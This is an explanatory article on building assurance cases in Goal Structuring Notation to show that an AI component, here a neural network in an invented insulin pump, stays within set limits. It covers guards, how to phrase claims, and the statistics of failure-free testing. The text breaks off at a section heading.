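# Assurance cases for bounding the authority of AI components in safety-critical systems

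## What bounded authority means, and why an AI component makes it hard to show

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case, and engineers often diagram its claims and evidence in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Safety cases are used mainly for safety-critical systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as systems whose failure could kill people, destroy significant property or damage the environment. Reactor protection systems, aircraft flight controls and insulin pumps all fit this definition.

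The practice began in the British nuclear industry. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to 1965, and the consultancy Risktec traces the idea to the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* in *Regulatory reform*. But that Act consolidated earlier law. The *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959* already required the minister to attach safety conditions to each site licence, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* links the founding of the nuclear inspectorate to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire.

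An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It may be a small neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, set by training) or a large language model that produces text and commands. Engineers tend to use such a component where nobody can write the full rule. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a British safety consultancy for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that anyone able to state the correct output for every input could probably program the function without AI. Without a full rule, the training data serves as the specification, and it may not match what the designer intended.

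The running example is an invented insulin pump that contains a small neural network. Every five minutes, the network takes the last hour of readings from a glucose sensor under the patient's skin and requests a dose of insulin, which a motor delivers. Too much insulin can push blood glucose so low that the patient loses consciousness or dies, and too little over many hours lets it climb to a dangerous level. The manufacturer wants to claim that the network can never cause the pump to deliver more than one unit at a time, or more than three units in any hour.

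That is a claim about the network's authority, which is the range of effects it can have on the system or the world without anyone's consent. A component has bounded authority if its effects stay within a stated range, whatever it requests.

### Authority in aircraft

Aircraft engineers have used "authority" in this sense for decades. Fehrm (2019), in *Bjorn's Corner*, explains it with the yaw damper, an automatic device that makes small rudder movements to stop an airliner's tail from wagging. The damper has limited authority because it can move the rudder through only a small part of its travel. If it fails, the pilot notices a harmless disturbance and switches it off, so the damper needs little redundancy or supervision. On the Embraer Phenom 300 business jet, the damper has its own small rudder below the tail, which makes the limit visible.

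Fehrm contrasts this with the Airbus A320, whose computers have full authority over the surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. A fault that commanded full deflection could break up the aircraft, so designers must ensure that no such fault occurs in the lifetime of the fleet. Engine computers can also have full authority. SKYbrary's *Full Authority Digital Engine Control (FADEC)* (2026) describes engine controls with no manual override; if the control fails completely, the engine fails. Designers must prove more about a function when it has more authority.

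*Flight Control Systems Properties and Problems* (McRuer and Johnston, 1975), which collects two decades of design troubles for NASA, describes how engineers protected against the hardover, a fault that drives an actuator to the end of its travel. The most common protection was to restrict the actuator to deflections too small to damage the structure. Some designers instead installed two, three or four copies of the equipment. Others chose an actuator that moves the pilot's stick along with the surface, so that the pilot feels what it is doing and can override it. They limit this actuator's force so that the pilot can overpower it, but it then stalls when the springs and friction it works against match that force, so an actuator with nominally full authority may have less in flight.

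Limits on authority also need to account for time. McRuer and Johnston describe a fast actuator of limited travel paired with a slow trim actuator of full travel. The slow one takes over when the fast one has stayed off centre for long enough. Fenton, Rawnsley and colleagues report a similar pairing in the automatic flight control system of the EH101 helicopter. Together the two actuators can reach full deflection, but more slowly. McRuer and Johnston also warn that if designers speed up the trim actuator to do the fast one's work, a runaway becomes dangerous because the pilot cannot overpower it. The pump needs its hourly limit for the same reason. Even at one unit per request, a network that makes a request every five minutes could deliver twelve units in an hour.

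Limited authority also protects an aircraft partly because a pilot is there to notice a failure and respond. A current US rule for helicopters in the eCFR (the online federal code), *§ 29.672 Stability augmentation, automatic, and power-operated systems*, requires a clear warning of any failure in such a system that could become unsafe if the pilot did not know of it. A sleeping patient can't be relied on to notice and respond, so the pump's limits have to work without that help.

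### Three ways to limit a component

Engineers could hold the network to its one-unit and three-unit limits in quite different ways, and what they can justifiably claim depends on which they choose.

They could build the limit into the hardware. Suppose the pump draws each dose from a chamber that holds one unit and takes a little over twenty minutes to refill. Then no network output can make the pump deliver more than three units in an hour, and the claim is "it cannot". The evidence consists of drawings, measurements and an analysis of how the chamber and its valves might wear or stick. None of it depends on how the network works. However, the limit makes the pump less useful because it also applies when the patient needs a fourth unit. Adelard notes that, for AI in general, restricting outputs to values known to be safe may cancel part of the reason for using it.

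A second option is a guard, a separate mechanism in software or hardware that checks each request and blocks, trims or replaces those outside the limits. The network may still ask for forty units, but the safety case claims that the request will be stopped. To support that claim, it has to show that every request passes through the guard, that the guard adds up the units correctly, and that it keeps working when other parts fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guards because they permit a strong case for the whole system on weak assumptions about the AI. They concede, however, that many guards need to know the state of the world, and that a self-driving car may need another AI component to recognise the surrounding traffic. A guard that only adds up units of insulin avoids this problem, but one that blocks insulin when the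 patient's glucose is falling still partly faces it, because it depends on the sensor.

Finally, the manufacturer could rely on the network's training. If the training data contained no excessive doses, or the training penalised them, the network may never request one. The manufacturer would then claim that the network does not request excessive doses, and the evidence would be a record of what it has done so far. Such a claim is of little use without a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assured system as one that we have good reason to believe will never, or only very rarely, show certain harmful behaviours, and they give once in a million demands as an example of "rarely". The pump's network makes about 105,000 requests a year for each patient. At that rate of failure, there would still be about a thousand excessive requests a year across ten thousand patients.

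Training a component to limit its requests cannot by itself establish bounded authority, because the bound has to hold whatever the component requests. If a network never requests forty units but the pump would deliver them on request, the network's authority is still unbounded. For the same reason, a count of violations means little unless the reader knows whether it covers requests or delivered doses. A pump with a working guard might log a hundred requests above the limit in a year without delivering an excessive dose, whereas a pump with neither guard nor chamber would deliver every dose requested above the limit.

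Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the "dependability" perspective, which relies on guards, from the "trustworthiness" perspective, which relies on the AI component itself. They see a continuum between the two, depending on how much a safety case relies on the component's own good behaviour, and they write from the dependability end. Their premise is that nobody can currently understand the inside of an AI component well enough to vouch for it. This judgement about the state of the art could change. It is hard to dispute for large models now, and somewhat easier to dispute for a network as small as the pump's.

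### What "non-deterministic" covers

People often say AI is hard to test because it is non-deterministic. Strictly, a component is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input on different runs. In conversation, people use the word for at least three things, which need different remedies.

Random sampling is the most familiar reason that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the surrounding program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can turn sampling off by having the program always take the most probable option.

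Small numerical differences can remain after that. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of adding can change the last digits of a long sum. Hardware that splits the work among many processors may add the numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The effect is usually too small to matter, but it can change which of two nearly tied options is chosen. In generated text, one changed word can alter everything after it. Using the same order every time removes the problem but generally slows the computation.

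The pump's network draws nothing at random, and it runs on one small chip that performs the same additions in the same order every time, so identical readings always produce an identical request. Adelard states that AI components in general give the same output for the same input, like any other software. That is true of this network, but not of a language model with sampling switched on.

The remaining problem is that nobody can predict what the network will do with untested readings. Making the component deterministic does not solve this, because the problem is not non-determinism in the strict sense. Suppose the network's input is twelve glucose readings, each a whole number from 40 to 400 milligrams per decilitre. Each reading has 361 possible values, so there are 361¹² possible inputs, or about 5 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a million a second would take more than 10¹⁷ years. Most of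 those sequences would never occur in a living patient, but no one has a list of the ones that would.

Ordinary software can have just as many inputs, but an engineer can read its code. If a program contains the rule "below 70, give no insulin", reading the code and testing it at 69, 70 and 71 is enough to show that it follows the rule at every other value. A trained network contains no such rule to read. Adelard observes that an AI model's output is often a poorly behaved function of its inputs, with exceptions in unexpected places, so good results on either side of an input do not guarantee a good result on the input itself. Retraining the network to correct one bad dose changes its behaviour on all inputs and may introduce new errors, so the earlier tests no longer provide much evidence.

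Adelard says that such a component's failures are in principle systematic, always occurring on the same inputs. But nobody can describe that set of inputs in practice, so Adelard considers it more workable to treat the failures as if they were random. Even with a deterministic pump, chance enters through the patient, whose meals, illnesses and exercise determine whether the next hour of readings is among the inputs that cause failure. The manufacturer learns nothing new about this network by running the same test twice. If a component samples its outputs, even a single input would need many runs to estimate how often it fails. Either way, unless someone can prove a property of the network mathematically, the manufacturer can test only a sample of the possible inputs.

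### Staying within limits and being safe

Even if the chamber or the guard works perfectly, the pump can still kill the patient while the network stays within its limits. If the patient's glucose is already low, three units over the next hour may be enough to cause a collapse. If the network requests no insulin for a whole day, glucose rises to a dangerous level.

Bounded authority ensures safety only if every effect within the bounds is harmless in every situation the system will meet. The yaw damper comes close to this because designers could limit rudder movement to a range small enough for the pilot to cope with. Adelard similarly says that using AI may be possible if its outputs stay in a region known to be safe even when the component fails. Insulin has no such fixed region because the safe dose depends on the patient's state at the time.

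A component that meets all its requirements can still contribute to an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often arise from unforeseen interactions among parts that all meet their requirements, sometimes in combination with a faulty part. They cite Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX as examples. Adelard adds that an AI component can satisfy requirements that are incomplete or that somebody misunderstood, and so do something nobody wanted.

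A bound is still useful because it limits the size of the worst single error. Doctors and engineers can then study how much harm three units an hour can cause, in which patients, and how soon someone would notice, instead of trying to anticipate everything the network might do. But they can rely on the answers only if the bound holds, and with an AI component much of the evidence for that comes from a finite number of tests. How far, then, can an assurance case support the claim that such a component stays within set limits on what it may command?

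## How an argument is built in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and references to evidence at the bottom. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and one of them, Tim Kelly, later set out methods for using it in his doctoral thesis. The current definition is the third version of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

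GSN is one of the two most widely used graphical notations for assurance cases, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026). ISO (2025) also mentions it in guidance on assurance cases for health software, which would include the software in an insulin pump.

### The pump in full

So far, the invented insulin pump has had two limits, one unit at a time and three units in any hour. The full example describes the requests and limits more exactly. Its figures are also invented and have no clinical basis.

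Every five minutes, the network requests a delivery rate in units per hour, and the motor holds the rate it receives until the next one arrives. Three limits apply:

- L1: The rate never exceeds three units per hour.
- L2: The total over any four hours never exceeds eight units.
- L3: The pump delivers no insulin while the latest measured glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre.

L1 preserves both of the earlier limits, because three units per hour is a quarter of a unit every five minutes. L2 is needed because insulin keeps working for several hours after delivery. At the full rate, a patient would receive twelve units in four hours, and much of their effect would overlap. L3 refers to measured glucose because the pump has only the sensor's reading to act on.

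The guard is a short, deterministic program, with fixed rules and no learned parts, that sits between the network and the motor. If the latest reading is missing or below 70, it sets the rate to zero. Otherwise, it cuts any rate above three units per hour to three. It then adds up what the pump has delivered in the previous three hours and fifty-five minutes, and lowers the rate if the next five minutes would take the total above eight units. For example, if the pump has delivered 7.9 units, the guard allows at most 0.1 unit over the next five minutes, a rate of 1.2 units per hour, even if the network's output is forty.

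### Elements and links

GSN has six main elements, each with its own shape.

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example from the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The motor delivers no more than the rate the guard commands |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how smaller goals support a larger one | Argument over each step from request to delivery |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Motor bench-test report |
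| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | Limits L1 to L3 |
| Assumption | Oval with the letter A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The guard's record of recent deliveries is complete |
| Justification | Oval with the letter J | A reason for choosing a claim or a strategy | Two separate safeguards give more protection than one |

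The wording of each element depends on its role in the argument. A goal is a full sentence with a single claim, so that a reader can accept or reject it as a whole. A solution is a noun phrase, such as the title of a report, because it does not contain a claim. A strategy explains a step in the argument but does not support the conclusion. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that an author should be able to delete every strategy without breaking the logic.

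Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs down from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, whereas a justification applies to that element alone. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then help to support itself.

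When an author draws two goals beneath a third in GSN, they claim that the two together form one reason that is enough to establish the third. Even if the author draws two separate strategies beneath a goal, both lines of argument count as necessary. The core notation has no separate arrow for lines of argument that would each be enough alone.

Authors can also leave part of an argument unfinished. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, so readers can tell a known gap from an oversight.

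### Working down from the claim

The standard includes Kelly's six-step method for building an argument from the top down. The author states the main goal (step 1) and adds the context a reader needs to judge it (step 2). The author then chooses a strategy for supporting the goal (step 3) and records the context, assumptions and reasons behind that choice (step 4). Applying the strategy produces smaller goals (step 5), and the author returns to step 1 with each. Once a goal is simple enough for evidence to support it directly, the author cites that evidence as a solution (step 6).

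The main goal should state what matters most to the reader. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against jumping ahead to a means of achieving it, such as claiming that a machine has interlocks when the question is whether the risk has fallen. "The pump has a guard" would be the same mistake, because the manufacturer's real goal is that delivery stays within the limits.

Suppose the manufacturer decides to argue over the two things that are supposed to achieve this, the guard and the network's training. For the guard, it follows the path from request to delivery. Its first draft looks like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

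- Goal G1: The pump never delivers insulin outside limits L1 to L3.
  - Context C1: Limits L1 to L3.
  - Context C2: Guard version 1.4 and network version 2.1.
  - Context C3: Adults with type 1 diabetes who wear the approved sensor.
  - Strategy S1: Argument over the guard and the network.
    - Justification J1: Two separate safeguards give more protection than one.
    - Goal G2: The guard keeps delivery within the limits, whatever the network requests.
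      - Assumption A1: The guard's record of the last four hours' deliveries is complete.
      - Strategy S2: Argument over each step from request to delivery.
        - Goal G3: Every command to the motor passes through the guard.
          - Solution Sn1: Analysis of the pump's wiring and software interfaces.
        - Goal G4: The guard's rules turn every possible request into a rate within the limits.
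          - Solution Sn2: Mathematical proof about the guard's rules.
        - Goal G5: The guard keeps working, or stops the motor, when another part fails. (Undeveloped.)
        - Goal G6: The motor delivers no more than the rate the guard commands.
          - Solution Sn3: Motor bench-test report.
    - Goal G7: The network never requests a rate outside the limits.
      - Solution Sn4: Report on simulation run R1.

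The guard branch is longer because each step needs its own evidence. It also shows a reader which parts of the argument to challenge. Assumption A1 would be false if changing the battery erased the guard's memory, because the guard would then start counting from zero and could allow another eight units. Goal G5 has no support yet.

Software tools can help produce evidence like the proof in Sn2. Yan and colleagues built a system that translates structured requirements into mathematical statements, checks them with several verification tools and inserts the results into the assurance case. They tried it on four robotic examples, including a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. They built it partly to keep assurance cases up to date. When engineers run the checks separately and then change the system, they may not repeat the checks, and the case can end up citing results for an old design.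 However, the tools check a model of the software, so if the pump's manufacturer used them, it would also need evidence that the installed guard matches the model.

### The leap in the test branch

The test branch has a single step, from the report on run R1 to the claim that the network never requests a rate outside the limits. In run R1, the manufacturer tested the network over 10,000 simulated patient-days, or 2.88 million requests. It counted as a violation any request that would have broken a limit if the motor had carried it out, and it found none.

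A reader can't infer "never" from that result. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls such a step a leap of faith and recommends adding intermediate goals as stepping stones. That works when the author has good reasons but has left them out. Here, the missing goal would have to be something like "a network with no violations in 10,000 simulated days will have none on any other day", and the manufacturer has no evidence for that. Claiming "never" extends the result to almost all of the roughly 5 × 10³⁰ possible inputs and to patients unlike the simulated ones. The group advises authors to ask whether they can justify words such as "all" and "every", and they should ask the same about "never".

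When the evidence doesn't fully support a goal and the author can't find more, the group advises rewriting the goal so that it states only what the existing evidence supports. The author then has to recheck every higher goal that relied on the old wording.

### Working up from the evidence

The standard's bottom-up method suits this repair. It has seven steps:

1. Collect the evidence.
2. Write a goal that states what each item of evidence shows.
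3. Combine these goals into higher ones.
4. Describe the strategy that connects each layer to the next.
5. Add any context that the reader needs.
6. Check back down the structure to see whether the lower goals are really enough.
7. Join the result to a goal that the assurance case already contains.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group offers the method mainly for projects that have many test reports but no argument to connect them. It recommends the method only to experienced authors, because spotting which claims will combine usefully takes skill. It also warns them not to use evidence to support a goal it does not directly relate to.

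For the pump, the author begins with the report on run R1. The goal directly above it should state only what the run showed: "Run R1 recorded no violation in 10,000 simulated patient-days." A claim about real use also requires that the simulated days be a fair sample of the days patients will actually have, and that the network in the simulation be the one in the pump. Engineers call the distribution of situations in real use the operational profile.

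If all of this holds, a standard statistical calculation gives an upper limit on the rate of violations. A network that broke the limits on 3 or more in 10,000 patient-days would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through run R1 without a violation. The author can therefore write:

- Goal G7 (rewritten): Network version 2.1 requests a rate outside the limits on fewer than 3 in 10,000 patient-days from operational profile P1, with 95% confidence.
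  - Context C4: Operational profile P1, which describes patients, meals, exercise, illness and sensor behaviour.
  - Strategy S3: Argument by statistical inference from a sample without violations.
    - Goal G8: Run R1 recorded no violation in 10,000 simulated patient-days.
      - Solution Sn4: Report on simulation run R1.
    - Goal G9: The patient-days in run R1 are a random sample from profile P1.
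      - Solution Sn5: Simulator validation report.
    - Goal G10: Run R1 used network version 2.1.
      - Solution Sn6: Software build record.

Each qualification limits where the result applies. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the claim doesn't cover the new version. If it starts selling the pump for children, the claim doesn't cover them either, because profile P1 doesn't include their days.

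The evidence now supports the rewritten goal, but that goal no longer supports its parent, G1, which claims that the pump never delivers insulin outside the limits. Among ten thousand patients, a violation rate just under 3 in 10,000 would still produce about a thousand patient-days a year with an excessive request. The rewritten goal also leaves out days that don't resemble profile P1. The test branch therefore can't support the claim of "never", and G1 depends on the guard branch alone, including assumption A1 and the unfinished goal G5.

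The manufacturer could weaken G1 to match, by claiming only that deliveries outside the limits are very rare. It might argue that such a delivery needs both a bad request and a guard failure, and multiply the two probabilities. That calculation assumes the two events are independent. If the network and the guard share a chip, a single memory fault could cause a bad request and disable the guard at the same time. The group lists this kind of hidden dependency among the things reviewers should look for.

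If the manufacturer instead keeps "never", it deletes strategy S1 and places the guard goal, G2, directly beneath G1. It moves the rewritten G7 to another part of the case, under the goal "The guard seldom has to override the network". That goal matters to patients, because a pump whose guard keeps intervening isn't giving the treatment the network calculated. But the goal concerns how well the network behaves, not the limits of its authority.

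### Recording challenges

Version 3 of the standard added a dialectic extension, which lets authors and reviewers record reasons to doubt an argument, which engineers call defeaters, in the diagram itself. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links the extension to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave is the lawyer who reviewed the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

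A challenge is an ordinary goal or solution with a dashed arrow that points to whatever it disputes. It can target any element or arrow, including another challenge. A cross over the target shows that the challenge has defeated it.

Suppose a reviewer reads the specification of the pump manufacturer's simulator and discovers that its glucose sensor never loses contact. Real sensors sometimes do, and profile P1 includes those gaps. The reviewer adds a defeater:

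- Goal G9 (defeated): The patient-days in run R1 are a random sample from profile P1.
  - Challenge from goal CG1: Run R1 leaves out the sensor dropouts in profile P1.
    - Solution CSn1: Simulator specification, section on the sensor model.

The reviewer has to choose carefully which part of the argument to challenge. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that people easily attack sound evidence when the fault lies in how the author has used it. The report on run R1 is accurate, so the reviewer instead challenges the claim that its days are a fair sample. The author hadn't written that claim down in the first draft, so the reviewer would have had to challenge the arrow between the report and G7.

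GSN has no rule for how far a defeat spreads upwards. The group leaves that to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in accompanying text. For the pump, the defeat of G9 also defeats G7, because the statistical calculation needs a fair sample. G1 is unaffected, since it no longer depends on G7.

The manufacturer could repeat the simulation with dropouts and cite the new report. It could instead remove dropouts from the profile, but the claim would then no longer cover days on which the network has to work with missing readings. If the reviewer had misread the specification, the manufacturer could dispute the challenge and, if it succeeded, remove the cross from G9. A finished case may also still show some defeaters as doubts that the people responsible have decided to accept.

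The standard also uses the terms "rebut" and "undercut" for kinds of defeater, but in two different ways. In its guidance on reviewing arguments, to rebut is to give evidence for the opposite conclusion, and to undercut is to attack the reasoning. For example, a car doing 80 miles per hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, but the fact that it is on a private road undercuts that inference. In the guidance on the dialectic extension, a challenger rebuts by offering a supported counter-argument and undercuts by only citing additional facts. The group acknowledges the inconsistency and promises to resolve it in the next version. The dropout challenge is a rebuttal in both senses.

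Assurance arguments are generally inductive, so true premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. A determined reviewer can always find another circumstance that could break the inference. The group therefore asks reviewers to use judgement and not to demand certainty, which no assurance case can provide.

### Claim points and patterns

Arguments about whether a step deserves trust would obscure the argument about the pump if they appeared in the main diagram, so Version 3 also introduced assurance claim points. A claim point is a small solid square on an arrow, or on an element that refers to a document or other item. It marks a point where a separate argument gives the reasons for confidence.

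The position of the square shows what kind of confidence is in question. A square on the solution that cites run R1 would lead to an argument that the report is trustworthy, for example that the logging software captured every request. A square on the arrow between G7 and its strategy would lead to an argument that the statistical method suits these data.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates claim points with a hypothetical insulin pump, unrelated to the one here. The group lists the remaining weaknesses in the evidence and argues that each is acceptable. One weakness is that a fault in the word processor could have corrupted the design document. The group accepts this because nobody has reported such faults, and because testing and analysing the finished pump should reveal any resulting error. The second reason is stronger, because an absence of reports means little unless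 somebody was looking for the fault.

Patterns let authors reuse the structure of an argument. A pattern is a goal structure with placeholders, such as "{guard} keeps {quantity} within {limit}". It can also leave structural choices open. A solid ball on an arrow means that the author may repeat the branch below it, a hollow ball means that the branch is optional, and a solid diamond means that the author must choose among alternatives. Before the case is final, the author must fill in every placeholder or supply a table of the missing values. The pump's manufacturer could write a pattern once and apply it to each of the three limits, or to another device.

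Someone might copy a pattern into a setting where it doesn't hold. L1 depends only on the requested rate, but L3 also depends on a sensor reading, so a pattern written for L1 would omit the claims about the sensor. The group therefore requires every pattern to have a written description, which should state where the pattern applies, what it assumes and what work remains after it is used.

GSN also has a modular extension for dividing the argument in a large case between teams or companies. For instance, the motor's supplier might provide the argument for G6. The manufacturer would then have to check that both companies assumed the same operating conditions, since a motor tested only at room temperature might behave differently in a cold bedroom.

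### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Adelard developed the other widely used notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes the two as looking similar except for their shapes and the direction of their arrows, which run from the support to the claim in CAE. He sees a larger difference in emphasis, since CAE users may write at length about why each step holds, whereas a GSN diagram conveys more of the argument through its structure. Having to explain in writing why 10,000 clean days justify the word "never" might have revealed the problem sooner. CAE's guidance also concentrates on building blocks for single steps, such as dividing a claim among the parts of a system, while GSN's patterns cover larger stretches of argument.

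### Correct form and a sound argument

GSN governs the form of an argument but does not calculate whether it holds. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. An arrow records only the author's assertion that one element supports another.

An argument can be correct in form and still contain faulty reasoning, as the pump's first draft does. The draft has no loops, every goal either has some support or is marked as undeveloped, and every solution refers to a document. The group says that software may be able to check some such features automatically, but these checks would not detect the flaw in the step from 10,000 simulated days to "never".

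People have to find that error, and the standard sets out a staged review for them. They first work out what the argument is, check its structure, and decide whether the author has explained enough for them to judge it. They then ask whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion, and whether the evidence exists and supports the claims as the author describes. At this stage they would object that run R1 covers only a small part of what the first G7 claimed. They may also object that a claim is too narrow. The group's example is a claim that a system is safe on Tuesdays, which would be of little use to someone approving it for the whole week.

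The international standard for assurance cases also deals mainly with form. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case* requires a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirements for their quality.

Rushby argues that neither GSN nor CAE fully defines what its diagrams mean, and that some of the meaning depends on the software an author uses. He gives assumptions and context as examples. Version 3, published six years later, does state how far each of these extends down an argument, but the group concedes that it has not yet clearly explained how the newer extensions work together.

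Rushby also sees no generally accepted method for assessing inductive arguments, whereas logic settles whether a deductive argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims in an inductive argument and calculate how doubt spreads through it, an approach he views with some optimism. GSN includes no such calculation. The "3 in 10,000" in goal G7 is only text, and the diagram would still be correct GSN if the manufacturer had typed "1 in a billion" instead.

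## What a run of tests without a violation can prove

The figure of 3 in 10,000 in goal G7 is calculated from the 10,000 clean patient-days of run R1. Suppose that in real use the network makes at least one request outside the limits on a fraction p of patient-days, and that the days are independent, meaning the outcome of one day doesn't change the odds for any other. The chance of a clean day is then 1 − p, and the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

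The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10,000 days, p is 0.0002995. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It is already close at 30 tests, giving 10% when the exact bound is 9.5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

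As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" here means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. If 100 manufacturers each tested a network that broke the limits on exactly 3 in 10,000 days, about five would see no violations and wrongly claim a lower rate.

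If 50,000 people use the pump, run R1 cannot rule out that an average of about 15 of them have at least one violating request each day. How many of those requests lead to an excessive delivery depends on the guard. The 50,000 users would accumulate 10,000 patient-days in less than five hours.

To claim fewer than one such day a year across all users, the manufacturer would need about 55 million clean patient-days. Collecting them would take 150,000 patient-years in a clinical trial, but about 15 hours in a simulator that ran 1,000 patient-days a second. With a good simulator, then, the strength of the claim usually depends on how closely the simulated days resemble real ones rather than on the number of tests.

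Requests are far from independent, because each shares eleven of its twelve glucose readings with the one before. Applying 3/n to the 2.88 million requests in run R1 would therefore give an unjustified figure of about one in a million. Counting whole days avoids this problem but doesn't show how many requests were excessive on a violating day, which could be anywhere from one to 288.

### After one violation

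Suppose run R1 had recorded one day with a violation. The first draft of G7, which said "never", would simply be false. The rewritten claim would survive with a higher number. The bound is now the value of p at which the chance of at most one violation is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p of about 4.74/n

With one violation in 10,000 days, the bound is 4.7 in 10,000, or about 24 of 50,000 users a day. One violation in about 15,800 days would give the original bound of 3 in 10,000, so it seems the manufacturer could run 5,800 more days and carry on as before.

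That works only if the manufacturer fixed the length of the run in advance. If it extends the run because it has seen a violation, a network whose violation rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass. Such a network has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt and a further 2.6% chance of passing on the extended one, or 7.6% in total, so the confidence is about 92% rather than 95%.

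More often, the manufacturer would retrain the network to remove the fault. The count for the new version then starts at zero, whether or not the day of the violation stays in the old record.

### Repeated runs of the same patients

Suppose the 10,000 clean days came from only 1,000 simulated patients, with ten runs each under different meals and exercise. If the network handles one patient's physiology badly, it will tend to fail on several of that patient's runs, so ten runs for one patient provide less information than one run for each of ten patients.

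The standard correction for this in survey statistics is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per patient and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same patient. With ten runs per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the effective sample falls from 10,000 to about 1,800 and the bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. Among 50,000 users, that means up to about 82 patient-days with a violation each day, instead of 15.

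The correction is approximate because it describes the spread of an average, and populations with the same correlation can differ in how often they produce a clean run. In one common model, each patient has a personal violation rate drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and the same correlation then gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000. The figure of 1.6 is near the cautious end. The bound ranges from 3 in 10,000 with no correlation to 3 in 1,000 if all ten runs of a patient always agree. Because this network is deterministic, ten exact repeats would give the manufacturer the upper limit.

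A clean run also gives no way to measure the correlation, because every result is the same. When testers do see failures, the data can show the dependence. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from software agents built on language models, draws 76 source tasks at random with replacement 5,000 times, keeping all cases derived from a task together, and takes a 95% interval from the spread of the results. If the pump's manufacturer applied this method to run R1, every redrawn sample would contain no violations, and the interval would run from zero to zero. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a value for the correlation and defend it.

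### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, the required failure rate is so low that no feasible number of tests could demonstrate it. Civil aviation is the usual example. A catastrophic failure of an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of that type, which regulators translate into about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than three centuries with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

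Two 1993 papers established the point for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that classical estimates lead to impractical amounts of testing. They also concluded that reliability growth models, which project a future failure rate from the faults found and fixed so far, do not remove the need for so much testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) restated the problem in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, writing that a system could be worse than required and still good enough to pass any feasible amount of testing.

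Bloomfield and Rushby express the same limit as a prediction. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely beforehand, the probability of m further clean tests after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is close to a half when m equals n. For 95% confidence, m can be only about a nineteenth of n. On that basis, run R1 would support a prediction of about 530 further patient-days without a violating request, equivalent to 15 minutes of use by 50,000 people.

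According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities don't ask for statistical evidence about design faults, and accept proof that the developer followed demanding engineering practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good production and independent checks, which include statistical testing. Statistical testing is practical there because a reactor has several layers of protection, none of which has to reach one in a billion alone. The target for the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station was one failure in 1,000 demands (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). About 4,600 tests without a failure would support that target with 99% confidence.

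*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What fleet mileage can bound

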